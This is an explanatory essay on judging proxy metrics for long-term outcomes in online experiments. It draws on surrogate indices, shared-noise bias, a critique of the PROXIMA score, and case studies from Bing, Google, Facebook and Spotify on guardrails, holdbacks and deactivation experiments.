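The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many quick measures into one prediction, the *surrogate index*. An analyst takes past users whose long-term outcomes she knows and fits a model *m*(*S*, *X*), the expected outcome for someone with short-term measures *S* and background *X*. She then applies it to a new experiment:

predicted effect = average *m*(*S*, *X*) in group B − average *m*(*S*, *X*) in group A

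*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this.

| Assumption | What it means for the reminder app |
|---|---|
| **Unconfoundedness** | Nothing but chance decides who gets which version, among users with the same background. An A/B test takes care of this. |
| **Surrogacy** | Given the short-term measures and the user's background, the version she had says nothing more about whether she stays. |
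| **Comparability** | Short-term measures predict retention in the new experiment just as they did among past users. |

If the analyst used only the completion rate, her index would predict that the repeating alert raises retention by 4.8 points (12 × 0.4), but the alert actually lowered retention by two points. Adding measures such as muted alerts and complaints would make surrogacy more plausible, because more of the alert's effect would pass through measures in the model.

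The index has done fairly well in practice. Netflix researchers tested it in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). Predictions from 14 days of data agreed with results at 63 days 95% of the time, but if most tests showed nothing worth launching, a rule that never launched anything would also agree most of the time. The accuracy of the recommended launches is more informative. By the 63-day results, 79% of them were right and about one in five was a mistake.

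*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against revenue over 18 months. When the index used more than a month of data, its estimates were indistinguishable from estimates based on the revenue itself. A targeting policy chosen using short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the status quo.

Sigerson and colleagues found that practitioners often prefer a simpler proxy, the early effect on the same measure they care about later. For example, a team interested in daily users at six months would look at daily users in the first week. Participants said elaborate indices seldom performed much better, and that people stopped trusting an index when nobody could explain why it had changed.

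### Judging a proxy by past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished experiments can build the analyst's second table on a large scale. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this at Google. They define *proxy quality* as the correlation between the effect a team measures on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

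proxy quality = (correlation of true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose ticks have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a noise ratio of 0.1, while prescription refills have a correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio of 3. Ticks have a quality of 0.48 and refills 0.40, so the team should use ticks. In an experiment ten times as large, both noise ratios fall to a tenth of their previous values, and refills become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.70 compared with 0.50 for ticks.

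One study used 307 A/B tests from a recommender system to combine three hand-picked metrics, with weights that depend on each test's size. The combination reached a quality of 0.302 on held-out tests, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. Under the study's modeling assumptions, a quality of 0.302 means that the measured proxy and the true outcome move in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is low for a carefully chosen proxy, although the figure includes many tests where the true effect is tiny and its direction hardly matters.

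#### Why shared noise flatters a proxy

Past experiments can also mislead, because a company usually measures both effects on the same people. If chance puts a few more organised users in group B, that group will have more ticks and better retention even if the new version does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple demonstration in which reshuffling who was in which group removes any real effect, yet strong relationships still appear between metrics across the fake experiments.

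For a single proxy, the observed pattern is a sum:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of shared noise

In a synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The observed correlation is 0.53. By the same arithmetic, true effects with a correlation of −0.5 would produce an observed correlation of +0.30, so a harmful proxy would look useful. The example is deliberately exaggerated, but they found noise correlations of about 0.6 for many real metrics.

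One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the proxy on one half and the outcome on the other. The halves contain different people, so their noise is independent. Other methods estimate the shared noise and subtract it.

Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that subtracting the shared noise can make the choice of proxy worse. For example, two proxies might have true covariances with the outcome of 1.0 and 0.8, and shared noise of 1.0 and 0.4, which gives observed covariances of 2.0 and 1.2. An exact correction shrinks the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2, but the random error from having few experiments stays the same. A team would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably.

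Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies on one platform. In simulations built from those data, the uncorrected method ordered a pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time, while the worst full correction did so 64% of the time. A mild correction that adjusted for the proxy's own noise but kept the shared noise did best, at 85%.

The result depends on metrics that went together across customers also tending to move together across experiments. On that platform they did, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so the shared noise favoured good proxies. In the reminder app's two tables, the relationships run in opposite directions, and leaving the noise in would favour the worst proxy. Provenzano recommends the split-half check to find out which situation a company is in. The evidence also comes from a single archive in which a few experiments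 provided most of the information, and no difference between methods on the real data was individually significant.

Teams can overestimate the payoff of a launch decision if they measure it with the same customers they used to make the decision. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the uncorrected method's apparent reward was 0.562, compared with 0.249 when the customers were different.

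All these methods assume that the next experiment resembles the past ones. A team that starts designing for the proxy breaks that assumption. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The archive of past experiments was accurate but included none like this one.

### What PROXIMA tests

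Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for how far a team can trust a proxy:

*R* = 0.6*C* + 0.2*DA* + 0.2(1 − *FR*)

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *DA*, or directional accuracy, is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. *FR*, or fragility rate, concerns groups of users, such as new or heavy users. A group is fragile in an experiment if the proxy moved one way for that group and the long-term outcome moved the other way for users overall.

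Examining groups separately is a good idea, because a change might raise completion among new users, who need the prompts, and lower it among people who have used the app for years. But PROXIMA's definition of fragility compares a group's proxy with everyone's outcome rather than the group's own. If a design helps most people but harms new users, and new users complete fewer reminders as a result, the proxy correctly reflects the harm, yet PROXIMA counts it as fragile. Small groups will also show some reversals by chance, and the method doesn't correct for that.

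Amudala tested the score on two public datasets. The first comes from a single advertising trial with about 14 million observations, which Amudala split at random into 50 parts and treated as separate experiments. The second covers 7,176 users of a short-video platform, and Amudala used it to simulate 30 tests of personalised against random recommendations.

| Best proxy | Advertising | Short video |
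|---|---|---|
| Rescaled correlation (*C*) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Directional accuracy (*DA*) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility rate (*FR*) | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| **Score (*R*)** | **0.80** | **0.62** |
| Launch decisions that matched the long-term outcome | 50 of 50 | 29 of 30 |

The last row averages about 98%, which is PROXIMA's headline result. But launching was the better choice for the long-term outcome in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests, so a team that launched everything without looking at any metric would have done equally well. The score also did not improve on plain correlation, which selected the same proxy.

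A deeper problem with the advertising data is that random slices of one trial all test the same treatment, so the true effect differs between slices only through chance differences in who is in them. The correlation across slices therefore mostly reflects noise shared by the proxy and the outcome, which a good test of a proxy needs to exclude. PROXIMA rejected only one proxy, the rate at which videos pause to load. Higher values of this measure are worse, and reversing its sign would have raised its advertising score from 0.35 to 0.65.

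Nobody has tested PROXIMA under real optimisation. In the simulations, no team designed anything to raise the proxy, so the results can't show whether the score would detect when a proxy stops working. Amudala suggests that fragility below 0.70 is tolerable if directional accuracy is high, but the simulations give little support for that threshold.

### Bing, Google and Facebook

A reasonable metric can improve in an experiment even when the product gets much worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Executives tracked Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and by those measures the bug was a large improvement.

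People searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicked more ads because the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues divided the query count into parts to find a better metric:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend on queries per session and sessions per user. When search improves, queries per session should usually fall, provided people still find their answers. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Suppose the average user goes from 10 sessions of 2 queries to 9.8 sessions of 2.25. Total queries rise by about 10%, which hides the drop in sessions, the first sign that people are leaving. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

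A later experiment gives better evidence of long-term effects than the bug, which doesn't show what would have happened over months. Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, and Sigerson and colleagues report that users first worked harder at their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

A surprising rise in revenue can be good news. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new layout for ad titles at Bing that raised revenue so much that it set off an alert for suspected errors. Repeated tests confirmed that the layout increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

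#### Ads that people learn to ignore

People change in response to what they see, which was a problem for Google. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studies *ads blindness*, a decline in people's inclination to click on ads, and *sightedness*, an increase in it.

Suppose a page with two ads gets 10 clicks per 100 searches, and doubling the ads raises this to 13. Over the following months, people learn to ignore the ads and become 30% less likely to click. Clicks fall to 9.1, below the original 10. If the learning follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, only about a fifth of the decline happens in the first two weeks. A two-week test would show 12.2 clicks, a gain of 22%, and the company would launch a change that eventually loses money.

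To isolate learning, researchers can show two groups different numbers of ads for a while and then show both the same number. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned. Hohnhold and colleagues developed experiments to measure this learning, and then a model to predict it from short-term metrics. According to Google's summary, *Focus on the Long-Term*, the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the effect, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) recounts that Google acted on the work by cutting ads on mobile searches by half. The change lowered revenue at first but raised it later.

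Users of other platforms may respond less to a change in ads. Stalinski (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension, and hiding 82% of their ads increased their time on the platform by only 6%. This doesn't conflict with the Google result, which measured clicks on ads rather than time spent. But the two results suggest that a company can't assume it will recover the revenue it loses by showing fewer ads.

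#### Fewer notifications

Facebook ran an experiment in which it sent some people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, as one would expect, since a notification brings some people back to the app that day. A team that judged the change after two weeks would have dropped it. But after more than a year, people with fewer notifications were spending more time on Facebook than the comparison group, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

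Instagram used to choose notifications partly by how likely people were to click on them. This favours people who would have opened the app anyway. The reminder app's two tables involve the same confusion. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram instead chose the notifications that would make the most difference to a person's use, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

Sigerson and colleagues collected two similar reversals:

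| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |

Most workshop participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. The participants expected reversals mainly with content quality, pricing, and games that push players hard to spend money. Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment at Microsoft in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. More often, an effect changes size but keeps its direction. At Pinterest, a change to notification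 badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

Microsoft's finding concerns one metric over time, so it is reassuring for a team that measures the right thing early, but less so for one that measures something else. The Bing fault, by contrast, raised one metric at the expense of another. Companies also tend to stop experiments that look very bad or very good, so the ones that run for a year are not typical.

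### Guardrails and holdbacks

A *guardrail metric* is one that a team isn't trying to improve but won't allow a change to damage. The reminder app's team might launch a design only if completion rises and retention doesn't fall by more than half a percentage point. Checking the second condition takes many users. With 10,000 users in each group and retention near 50%, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the test could miss most of the losses in the analyst's table. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 77,000 users in each group.

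Adding guardrails protects more outcomes but also causes more false alarms. If ten independent guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one.

Guardrails can also miss harm that accumulates slowly. If each of fifty launches lowers retention by a tenth of a percentage point, no single test will detect the drop, but together they lower it by five points. A company can detect the combined effect with a *holdback*, which keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for months and compares them with everyone who got the changes. Facebook has had such a group, which *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes as a way to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments.

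In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg explains that after an A/B test, Spotify often gives the new version to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old one for several weeks so it can measure retention at, say, six weeks. Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later discover that the long-term metric had barely moved. A bigger "like" button, for instance, would produce more likes without helping anyone find music they love. Schultzberg also recommends tracking several different proxies, since a change that inflates one is unlikely to inflate them all.

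For an app with a million users, a 10% holdback measures retention to within about 0.3 points, and a 1% holdback to within about one point. The larger holdback is more precise but keeps any real improvements from 100,000 people. Engineers also have to keep the old version running. If the company makes fifty changes during that time, the holdback shows their combined effect but not which ones were harmful.

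Long holdback experiments sometimes support the proxy. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on mostly chronological feeds, and that for months or years these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. Ranking largely by predicted engagement therefore seems to produce a lasting increase in use. These experiments changed only the users' own feeds, so they provide little evidence about what happens when everyone who posts adapts to the ranking.

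### Paying people to leave

*Deactivation experiments* test whether a product as a whole is good for people. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with friends and family and watched more television alone. They became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Their reported wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

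This experiment directly tested whether more use means a better life, and for these participants it didn't, on average. But everyone knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers about wellbeing. Their friends stayed on Facebook, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone left together. Researchers also have to pay each participant, and the result concerns the whole product, so it gives little guidance to a team choosing between two buttons.

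Combining deactivation with a holdback can answer a narrower question, such as whether ads change how much users value a product. From 2013 to 2025, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used a deactivation experiment to compare how much people with and without ads valued Facebook, and found no significant difference. Several of the investigators worked for Meta, which earns its money from ads, though the random assignment makes the comparison hard to bias.

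### Retention is still a proxy

Most of these experiments end by measuring retention, activity or revenue, which the people who run them call the long-term outcome. These measures are still proxies for what users value, unlike death, the final outcome in CAST. A man who deletes a reminder app after finishing his antibiotics counts as a loss in retention, even though the app served him well. A woman who stays because her whole medication history is locked in the app counts as a success, as do the students who used TikTok while wishing that nobody had it.

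The same goes for the Facebook notification test. An increase in time spent is better evidence when measured after a year than after a week, because people have had a chance to tire of the product, but it still doesn't show that they were glad they spent that time.

A team can also use a holdback to measure effects that retention misses, since random assignment works for any outcome the team measures. The reminder app's team could count pills for a few hundred people in each group, but that would cost far more per person than measuring retention, which the company's servers already record.
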